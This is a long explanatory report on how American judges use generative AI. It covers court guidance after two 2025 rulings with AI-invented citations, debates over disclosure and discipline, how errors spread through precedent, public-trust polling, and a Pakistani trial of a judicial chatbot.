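Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office, set up an AI task force in 2025 that includes judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff. Its guidance went out to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. That is very little time for a committee to agree on a policy, so the work had probably begun before the two rulings became news.

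The courts declined to give Bloomberg Government a copy. The best available description is in the October 2025 letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to Senator Grassley. According to the letter, the guidance makes these main points:

- Judges should be wary of delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and should take extreme care when using it on novel legal questions.
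- Users should review everything AI generates and verify it independently.
- People who use AI, and people who approve its use, are accountable for the resulting work.
- Users should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.
- Courts should consider defining the tasks for which people may use locally approved tools.

MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* describes the guidance as voluntary. Judges were responsible for their rulings long before AI, and the letter mentions no penalty for ignoring the advice, although its point about accountability sounds firmer than the others. The guidance lists factors to weigh when deciding whether to disclose AI use, such as confidentiality and local rules, and leaves the decision to the user.

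Rodriguez said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. Individual judges then decide whether to set rules for their chambers, and about a quarter of those who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues reported having none. A law clerk who moves to a new judge may find that the judge forbids uses of AI that the previous one encouraged.

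### Has permanent policy followed?

When the two judges' letters came out in October 2025, Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" AI policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. More than a year later, the federal courts have not adopted any for judges.

The Judicial Conference could do so. It makes national policy for the federal courts and meets twice a year. AI misuse was among the most discussed topics at its September 2026 meeting, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the task force, gave a progress report afterwards. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, says the group's 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and produced 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance.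 Thomas expected to present more within the following year, after which the matter would go on the Conference's agenda. A permanent policy is therefore unlikely before 2027.

Besides rulings, the task force's issues include information security, probation and the work of public defenders. Thomas also described uses of AI that carry less risk than drafting. People without lawyers filed 49% of the Ninth Circuit's appeals in 2025, often by hand, and the court has used AI to turn handwriting into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check whether filings meet technical requirements. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, said the clerk's office then asks people to fix and refile their papers, so the software does not reject anyone's appeal. A policy strict enough for AI-drafted opinions could easily be too strict for these tasks.

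The federal courts have also been working on AI rules for litigation. Conrad's letter describes a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would address machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert witness. The public could comment on it until February 2026. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project, partly because of the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if Rule 707 is adopted, it would govern the evidence parties bring to court, not what judges do in chambers.

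Congress does not appear to have passed any law on judges' use of AI. A bipartisan bill, the *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, would create a task force, but only to study speech-to-text software. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts* reports that the task force would have 15 members, including 11 outside experts. Judges and appeals courts rely on accurate transcripts, but the bill would not cover the drafting of rulings.

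### The Sedona guidelines and the state courts

Judges who want more detailed advice can turn to the guidelines that the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published in February 2025. Dixon and colleagues wrote them as members of an American Bar Association (ABA) working group, but the guidelines represent only their writers' views and are not binding.

The guidelines allow a fairly wide range of uses. ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* lists legal research, help drafting routine orders, and searching and summarizing depositions, exhibits and briefs. For research, the guidelines call for a tool trained on a comprehensive collection of precedent and a user who knows it can still be wrong. They also warn that the same prompt can produce different answers at different times. A judge who relies on an AI answer should therefore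 save a copy.

State courts have gone further than the federal courts in writing official policies. California Courts (2025) published a model policy that requires users to correct AI errors and makes them responsible for material they produce or authorize. The policy also calls for a label on work provided to the public if a "substantial portion" was AI-generated. That phrase would be hard to apply to a ruling. If a judge starts with an AI draft, rewrites half and checks the rest, people could reasonably disagree about whether a substantial portion is still AI-generated.

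California's plan also included a rule of court about generative AI policies and a standard for judges' own use of AI, both due in September 2025. California courts must follow a rule of court, but a standard is a recommendation, so judges have more freedom in deciding cases than the existence of a statewide AI rule might suggest.

New York's policy makes judges and staff responsible for their own work and warns them against including biased material, according to PYMNTS. The New York State Unified Court System announced further recommendations in January in *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). The District of Columbia's local courts adopted a policy in July 2025 that forbids users from delegating decisions to any AI tool, according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*.

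A ban on delegating decisions to AI would have done little to prevent the known failures, though hardly anyone objects to such a ban. By Neals's and Wingate's accounts, the false material came from using AI for research and drafting, which most of these policies allow.

The Los Angeles court has said that its trial of Learned Hand covers research and administrative support but no judicial decisions. These limits have the same difficulty, because research can settle most of a case. Suppose Ruth Calder's judge reads in the tool's research that California law excuses a late filing when the employer sent the letter to an old address. If that is right, the judge has little left to decide except where Bexley sent the letter. An error about the law would make the ruling wrong even though the tool had stayed within its limits.

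### Which safeguard prevents which failure?

Most proposals combine several of the safeguards below.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in chambers | Chatbot text from staff who follow the rules | Staff who break the ban, and false text in lawyers' drafts |
| Approved tools only | Most invented cases, and leaks of confidential material | Misread cases |
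| Independent verification | Errors that someone can check against a source | Arguments and facts the AI left out |
| Second review | Errors the drafter overlooked | Errors that both readers overlook |
| Disclosure to the parties | Reliance on AI material that nobody had a chance to answer | AI use that the judge doesn't know about |
| Keeping the original order on the docket | Corrections that hide what went wrong | The error itself |

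Bans have the weakest record, since the New Jersey intern broke both the chambers' ban and the law school's. Goddard, the California magistrate judge, told Bloomberg Government that it is best to "run towards technology, not away from it". She also said that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with AI, and may assume that it is fine. David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, would rather show interns when not to use it. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, reported that a panel of three judges similarly preferred practical rules to blanket bans, though they spoke at an event run by Everlaw, a company that sells AI to lawyers.

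A ban on AI use is easy to understand, and a judge who has no time to supervise that use may be wise to impose one. But the judge still has to check drafts as if someone had ignored the ban.

Rodriguez's staff must clear any new AI tool with him, run AI text through Microsoft Word's editing features and check it in Westlaw or Lexis. The check has to use a source other than the tool that wrote the text, because a chatbot that invented *Marlow v. Tidewater Freight* may also confirm that the case is real. These steps would easily catch *Marlow*, but not the false plaintiffs and witnesses in Mississippi.

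Keeping the original order is the easiest safeguard. Wingate had removed his original order from public access, and the Fifth Circuit wrote that it was "lucky" the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion, according to Robinson. Without that copy, the appeals judges could have seen the fake case in the corrected order but not the invented plaintiffs and declarations in the original. A general rule could, without defining AI, require courts to leave a replaced order on the docket, as Grassley wanted, and to put the true date on the new one.

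### Should judges disclose their use of AI?

Mystal complains that nobody can argue on appeal against reasoning they can't examine, which is a strong argument for disclosure. If the losing party knows that AI summarized the evidence, they have an idea where to look for mistakes. Disclosure is most useful before the ruling, when the lawyers can still correct the judge.

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, gave an early example of disclosure in a 2024 insurance case. In a separate opinion, he described asking ChatGPT what "landscaping" means and whether it includes installing an in-ground trampoline, and he reproduced the answers. Anyone who disagreed could see exactly what the software had contributed. But Newsom wanted to discuss the technology openly, and a judge who uses it to get through a backlog has much less reason to write about it.

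One argument against disclosure is that judges don't usually reveal which law clerk wrote a draft, or how much of it they kept. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, told ABA Journal that most judges have clerks write first drafts but that "the judge is responsible for the final opinion". Scheindlin was not discussing disclosure, but if the judge is responsible for every word, it is less obvious why the parties need to know whether a person or a program wrote the first version. This argument is stronger for drafting than for research, where AI may supply facts or law that neither side has seen.

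Requiring judges to disclose all AI use could make disclosure meaningless, because ordinary cite-checking products now include AI and nearly every ruling would carry a notice. It might also encourage losing parties to attack good rulings just because the judge disclosed using AI. The federal guidance advises judges to consider disclosure, which avoids these problems but lets them decide not to disclose.

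The content of a notice matters more than whether there is one. "Chambers used AI in preparing this order" would be almost useless to Calder's lawyer, while "Chambers used AI to summarize the parties' statements of fact" would give the lawyer a reason to check whether the judge had seen the June date. The more specific notice would also apply to far fewer rulings than a notice about any use of AI.

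### What can happen to a lawyer, and to a judge

Courts can fine a lawyer who cites invented cases, remove the lawyer from the case or refer the matter to the state bar. In September 2026, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that a federal judge had barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 toward the other side's costs. In July, however, a federal judge in Michigan found that the government had probably cited an AI-generated case but only told it not to do so again, according to Axios. Nobody has an official count of such sanctions, because the Administrative Office collects data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases.

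Rule 11, which makes lawyers vouch for what they sign, has no equivalent for judges. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, called the duty to explain "a one-way street" in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. Lawyers must account to judges for their mistakes but can't demand the same in return. Frohock warned that the public might never learn what happened in New Jersey and Mississippi. Both judges soon explained themselves to a senator but left important questions unanswered.

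The usual remedy is an appeal, which can correct the ruling but does not penalize the judge. Reassignment, as in Mississippi, removes the judge from one case. A circuit's leaders can also limit a judge's future work. In 2017, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge stopped assigning new civil cases to Wingate because of a backlog, Law360 reported. No court appears to have done this over AI errors.

Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. The chief judge of the circuit normally reviews it first and must decide whether it concerns the judge's conduct or only disputes the ruling. Pryor, the chief judge of the Eleventh Circuit, dismissed a 2026 complaint unrelated to AI partly because its allegations were "directly related to the merits" of the judge's decisions. This limit keeps losing parties from turning appeals into disciplinary cases, but it also makes AI errors harder to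 treat as misconduct, because an invented case is part of the ruling. A complaint would probably have a better chance if it accused the judge of signing an order without reading it, or of misleading people about how the errors occurred.

Bruce Green, who directs an ethics center at Fordham Law School, told Law360 that judges who cite nonexistent decisions or untrue facts violate the code of conduct's requirement to work "competently and diligently", whether or not AI caused the error. But he thought a penalty over a single episode was "highly unlikely". Frohock called the code "largely aspirational".

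A circuit's judicial council can reprimand a judge or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases, but it cannot remove a judge with life tenure. If the misconduct is serious enough, the council can refer the matter to the Judicial Conference, which can tell the House of Representatives that impeachment may be justified. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2024) described one complaint, unrelated to AI, that had reached its conduct committee this way. A judge can be removed only if the House impeaches and the Senate convicts, and Congress seems unlikely to do that over an unreviewed draft.

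Bankruptcy and magistrate judges, who make up 931 of the 1,738 judges on the Northwestern researchers' list, have less protection. They serve fixed terms, and other federal judges can remove them for incompetence, misconduct or neglect of duty, or decline to reappoint them. Green also thought state judges were more likely to face consequences for this kind of mistake in states with a judicial disciplinary body.

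There appears to be no public report of a misconduct complaint against Neals or Wingate over the 2025 rulings, but someone may have filed one. Pryor's order refers only to the "Subject Judge", and a chief judge could have dismissed a complaint about either ruling in an order that also left out the judge's name.

### Should judges meet a stricter standard than lawyers?

Grassley says judges should be held to a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who favors using AI, told Axios that judges must be more thoughtful about it than lawyers because if a judge signs an order with something wrong in it, "that's the law". One expert told The Washington Times (2025) that AI-generated errors are "a serious failure of basic judicial duties" and not just mistakes for an appeals court to fix.

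Commentators disagree about enforcement, but hardly anyone argues that judges should be less careful than lawyers. Green thought Neals and Wingate had presumably learned their lesson and that public embarrassment was enough to reinforce it. Zac Henderson, a researcher at a San Francisco law school, pointed out that judges issue an enormous number of orders and that nearly all of them avoid this mistake.

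Henderson may be right, but nobody has measured how many faulty rulings go unnoticed, and embarrassment can deter judges only when an error becomes public. A better argument for restraint is that federal judges have life tenure so that they can rule against powerful people without fear for their jobs. Wingate's order blocked a law on one of the most divisive subjects in American politics. If a judge could lose pay or position over errors in such an order, the law's supporters would have a strong reason to hunt for errors and call them misconduct.

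That argument is much weaker against requiring judges to explain their errors. A court could require any judge who withdraws a ruling because of false citations or facts to file a short account of how the errors got in and who checked the draft. Judges would then have a duty that lawyers already have, but nobody could use it to punish them for an unpopular decision. Other chambers could also learn from these accounts.

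### Can judges train each other?

The Judicial AI Consortium would rather prevent errors through education than punish them. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, founded it with Schlegel and Rodriguez. Braswell told Axios that judges tend to approach fast-moving technology "from a place of fear" and that the group tries to start from knowledge instead. Schlegel compared the problem to the time a lawyer appeared as a cat in a video hearing, after which courts kept using Zoom. Rodriguez called AI a work in progress for both lawyers and judges.

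Judges may well learn this more easily from each other than from a salesperson or a technical manual, because another judge knows the daily work of chambers and which shortcuts are tempting. Liam O'Grady, who retired from the federal bench in Virginia in 2023, told Axios that for many judges AI is like learning a new language at 60 or 70. Braswell has described her own use of AI in a webinar that Thomson Reuters covered. The company's research institute began a training program for judges with the National Center for State Courts in late 2025, according to ABA Journal. Thomson Reuters sells AI to courts, which is another reason for judges to have a source of training that doesn't sell it.

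The consortium's founders are enthusiastic about AI, though, and judges who join a group to learn about it are probably not the ones most likely to sign a bad draft. Training is mostly voluntary. The National Center for State Courts told Law360 in June 2026 that it knew of no state court system that required judges to take AI training, and fewer than a third of the federal judges in the Northwestern survey had attended any AI training from their court administration. No published evidence yet shows that trained judges issue fewer faulty rulings.

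Training only judges would also miss staff like the intern and the law clerk who used the chatbots in 2025. But a judge who has used these tools is more likely to guess that staff are using them too, and to know what to ask when a draft arrives suspiciously fast. Braswell also worries that too much attention to hallucinations could distract judges from other problems, such as bias and access to justice.

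## Do AI errors weaken the authority of courts?

Some experts in Wu's article feared that AI could compromise judges' authority, a broader claim than Posner's warning about gambling on a tool that invents things. The broader claim covers several kinds of damage, and each needs its own evidence. An AI error may harm the people in the case, introduce false law into other cases, make the public record unreliable, or reduce public trust in the courts. The rulings of 2025 and 2026 show harm to parties and to the record, and lawyers cited at least one flawed ruling in a separate lawsuit. But no study appears to show that AI has reduced trust in American courts.

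### Harm to the parties and the record

Harm to the parties is the easiest kind to establish. In *H. C.*, a mother who wanted protection for her son waited 17 months for an appeals court to reverse a ruling based on the wrong definition of abuse. In *CorMedix*, the court reached the same result in its corrected opinion, so the errors probably did the two sides little harm beyond legal fees.

Fake citations can hurt the people in a case even when a judge catches the errors. Axios reported that a federal judge in Mississippi cancelled a civil trial and punished four lawyers in June 2026 because both sides had cited invented cases. The clients did not get their trial, whether or not they knew about the AI.

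Neals and Wingate damaged the record in both of the 2025 cases by taking their original rulings off the docket. Anyone outside the case who finds a reference to Neals's first opinion in another court's files can no longer look it up on his docket, and will have trouble working out what was wrong with it.

### How the CorMedix opinion reached another lawsuit

The shareholders suing Outlook Therapeutics sent their judge the *CorMedix* opinion as supplemental authority, which is a recent ruling that a party points out after finishing its briefs. Outlook's lawyers told the other side about some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers then said they would withdraw the notice, according to ABA Journal. Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* places Outlook's complaint about the errors earlier in July 2025 than the letter that led Judge Neals to withdraw the opinion.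 Lawyers in the Outlook case therefore knew for a while that the opinion was unreliable before it was withdrawn.

The shareholders had good reason to cite *CorMedix*. To win, they must show that executives knew their statements were misleading or recklessly ignored the possibility, and several of the opinion's errors made this look easier. Neals's opinion cited *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* as applying a doctrine that lets courts assume executives know about problems with their company's main product, but the judge in *Dang* had rejected that argument and dismissed the suit. The opinion also cited a 2007 decision as holding executives responsible for certifying their company's reports despite known failures in its controls. That court had dismissed the suit too. One of the invented quotations was "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive."

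Errors like these spread more easily than the false statements about CorMedix. A made-up remark by the company's chief executive is useless in a suit against anyone else, but a general rule about what executives must have known could help shareholders in almost any fraud case. Above the Law noted that the legal conclusions were not necessarily wrong, even where the support for them was, but raised the concern that mistakes could compound because American courts build law on earlier rulings.

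Suppose the judge in Ruth Calder's case cites *Marlow v. Tidewater Freight* for a rule that excuses late filing when a letter went to an old address. A second judge adopts the rule and cites the Calder ruling for it. Bexley then discovers that *Marlow* is fake, and the first judge withdraws the ruling. Anyone who looks up the Calder ruling will see a warning, but the second ruling stays in force. A third judge may cite only that second ruling, without mentioning *Marlow*. Withdrawing a ruling does not correct the ones that relied on it, so someone has to trace the rule back to its source.

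AI research tools could make the source of a legal rule harder to trace. In the Stanford tests, Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without naming the cases.

There appears to be no published example of a judge adopting AI-invented law from another judge's ruling. *CorMedix* came close, but the problem was easier to catch there because the other side had well-paid lawyers and the opinion was withdrawn after only three weeks. A longer chain of rulings would be much harder to notice.

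### What people think of judges who use AI

*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on public trust. The researchers recruited about 1,800 US adults online, in equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a judge setting bail and half about a judge passing sentence. The researchers randomly varied whether the judge relied on personal expertise, an AI tool, or both.

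Participants rated legitimacy and fairness from 1 to 5. They also picked words that fitted the story. The researchers added a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracted one for each negative word, such as "biased".

| What the judge relied on | Legitimacy | Fairness | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
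| AI tool only | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

Using AI alongside expertise lowered legitimacy by only 0.08 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers typically vary). Leaving the decision to AI lowered it by 0.18. The word score fell much more, probably because it concerned the judge in the story, while most of the legitimacy questions were about judges in general. People seem to think much worse of a judge who leaves a decision to AI, but only a little worse of judges as a group.

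Fine and colleagues also report that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than other participants did. Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings overall, 3.30 compared with 3.21 for White and 3.19 for Hispanic participants. However, the researchers found no reliable evidence that this gap depended on whether the judge used AI, so it may reflect how the groups rated judges in general.

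Other research also finds that people dislike decisions made by AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges. It also cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found automated risk scores unacceptable in parole decisions and 42% found them acceptable. *Algorithms in the court* reports similar distrust of fully automated judging, but notes that outside the courts, people's views of an algorithm's fairness can depend on the task.

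People object less to AI that assists judges. Glavina's *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?* describes recent findings that people tend to accept AI-supported decisions if they think the tools improve the service and leave humans accountable. Glavina has designed an experiment to find out how much reliance on AI the public will tolerate.

None of this research answers the question raised by the 2025 rulings. The stories used by Fine and colleagues described AI that helps decide bail and sentences, but did not include a mistake by the tool. There appears to be no experiment on a judge who uses AI only for legal research, the most common use in the Northwestern survey, or on one who signs an order containing fake cases. A useful experiment would give everyone a story with the same false citation, blamed on a chatbot in half the stories and on a careless law clerk in the other half, and compare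 how much trust each group lost.

### Has trust in US courts fallen because of AI?

NCSC's *State of the State Courts* (2025) found that a majority of registered voters thought AI would do the courts more harm than good. Its pollsters questioned 1,000 voters online in mid-November 2025, about three weeks after Neals and Wingate admitted that their staff had used chatbots. Only 31% believed AI would help state courts work faster and more efficiently, and 18% didn't know, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*. NCSC mentioned news of fake evidence and hallucinations as the background to this pessimism, but its summary has no data on people's reasons.

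In the same poll, however, 62% had a great deal of trust or some trust in their state courts, compared with 63% in 2024 and 61% in 2023. Trust held steady while fake citations became a regular news story. The poll's margin of error is 3 points, so it could easily have missed a small decline, but not a collapse.

Trust in the federal courts is lower. In late September 2026, Jones (2026) reported for the polling company Gallup, in *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings*, that trust in the judicial branch was at or near its historical low. It was 49% in 2025, and the previous low was 47% in 2022.

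| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2024 | Confidence in the judicial system and courts | 35% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Trust in the federal judicial branch | 49% |
| NCSC, November 2025 | Trust in state courts | 62% |
| Gallup, July 2026 | Approval of the Supreme Court | 33% |
| Gallup, September 2026 | Approval of the Supreme Court | 34% |

These polls asked different questions, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. The September approval figure comes from *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026), which also put disapproval at 61%, tied for the record. In April 2026, McCormack dated the 35% figure to "last year", but *Americans’ trust in judicial system and courts drops to a record low* (Whitehurst, 2024) had reported it in December 2024.

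Gallup's explanations for the declines are political. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) attributes the July result to a steep drop among Republicans, after a term with several major rulings for and against the Trump administration. Gallup also suggested that Donald Trump's legal cases might explain some of the fall in confidence between 2023 and 2024. Democrats' trust in the judicial branch fell from 50% in 2021 to 25% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

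*Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in all three branches of the federal government was at a record low by October 2026. Judges' use of AI would not explain why people also lost trust in Congress and the presidency. AI errors may still have had a small effect, but these polls can't separate it from other causes, and many respondents have probably never heard of Neals or Wingate.

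### What judges told Amy Cyphert

Cyphert, the West Virginia law professor, told Axios that AI could be "an incredible value adder" for the federal judiciary, but that it could also undermine confidence in judges when that confidence is already at a historic low.

All 13 early adopters whom Cyphert and her colleagues interviewed in late 2025 raised hallucinations, and Cyphert told West Virginia University that the judges were very aware that "even a single error like that could affect confidence in the courts". NCSC lists negative public perception as a separate risk, so judges may lose trust by using AI even if they make no mistakes. The small drop in legitimacy that Fine and colleagues measured gives this some support. Disclosing AI use, which NCSC suggests courts consider, could therefore reduce trust in a judge in the short run.

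Law360 reported that many of the judges had seen an AI tool cite a fictitious case or misdescribe a real one. Several had stopped using generative AI for legal research because checking its results took as much time as it saved. Others treated it like an intern and gave it only questions whose answers they roughly knew. Some used it to draft opinions, but only after deciding the case themselves. They also avoided uploading confidential documents to open tools, and one feared "cognitive atrophy" among lawyers who leave too much of their work to AI.

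The interviews are good evidence of what careful judges fear, but they can't show that the public will react as those judges expect. Judges may well overestimate how closely people follow their opinions.

### Human judgment and long waits

John Kralik, who retired after 16 years on the Los Angeles County Superior Court, thinks a court's authority depends on a person doing the judging. He was responding to the court's test of Learned Hand, an AI tool that produces first drafts of tentative rulings. He wrote that California's constitution and statutes are based on the assumption that judges are people who hear cases and have a duty to decide them. Human judges make stupid mistakes, but they have to defend their reasoning publicly. Appeals courts can correct them and a state commission can discipline them, while litigants have no such way to hold a programmer to account.

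A judge who signs an AI draft is just as responsible for it as for any other ruling, so this argument is stronger against AI that decides cases than against AI that writes drafts. Kralik replies that the draft may influence the decision. He cites Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman, who feared that a computer-generated ruling could predispose a judge to its result.

Kralik's best argument is that if an AI tool misreads a precedent, the same mistake may turn up throughout the court, whereas one judge's misreading affects that judge's cases. Trial judges who disagree about a new question also give the appeals courts several answers to choose from. Learned Hand's chief executive hopes that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California, but Kralik considers a lack of independent thinking a bigger problem than a lack of uniformity.

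He wants courts to stop paying to develop such programs (he puts the Los Angeles contract at $300,000), to tell litigants when judges use them, and to let any judge refuse to use them. He would also bar judges from using secretly developed tools that litigants can't get. He proposes adding at least 100 judges to address the backlog, though he doesn't show how he arrived at that number.

McCormack responds that people lose faith in courts that never get to their cases. One of her examples is a defendant whose motion had gone unread for two years. Thomson Reuters reports that 68% of courts had staffing problems last year and that nearly half of court professionals said they lacked the time to finish their work. Like McCormack, Kralik has ties to private arbitration. He is affiliated with ADR Services, which forbids its arbitrators to let AI draft awards.

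Delay plausibly damages trust, but McCormack's evidence doesn't establish this, since Gallup links the declines to politics. NCSC found that the share of Americans who think state courts provide equal justice fell from 62% in 2014 to 44% in 2025. It attributes the fall to politics, money, racial bias, and the cost and complexity of going to court. It doesn't list delay, although slow cases are usually expensive.

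### Has AI made courts faster?

The best evidence comes from Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani cases and statutes before answering. They gave 1,197 judges the tool and training in how to use it. Another 180 got the tool with only a general course on technology and law, and the other 182 got just the general course.

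Court records cover whole districts, so the researchers compared districts with more and fewer trained users. In a district where about 20% of judges had the tool and the training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, which is some evidence that the judges were not simply rushing.

The gain looks surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, yet trained judges logged in to the tool only about one and a half times a week on average. The true effect may be smaller, or something else may have helped those districts. The records also cover only about nine months after the first judges received the tool.

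Mehmood and colleagues measured how many cases judges closed but not how long people waited. Closing more cases should eventually shorten the wait, unless new filings rise as fast. The researchers found no decline in the length or readability of opinions. An AI comparison of judges' opinions from before and after the trial slightly favored the later ones from judges who had the tool and training. But none of these measures counts invented citations, and it will take several years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

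The effect may be different in American courts, because Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and only a quarter of the judges in the trial were familiar with chatbots beforehand. No American court appears to have published comparable figures. Michigan's Supreme Court began using Learned Hand in 2025 and Los Angeles announced its trial in March 2026, so both could now report how long similar motions were pending with and without the tool.
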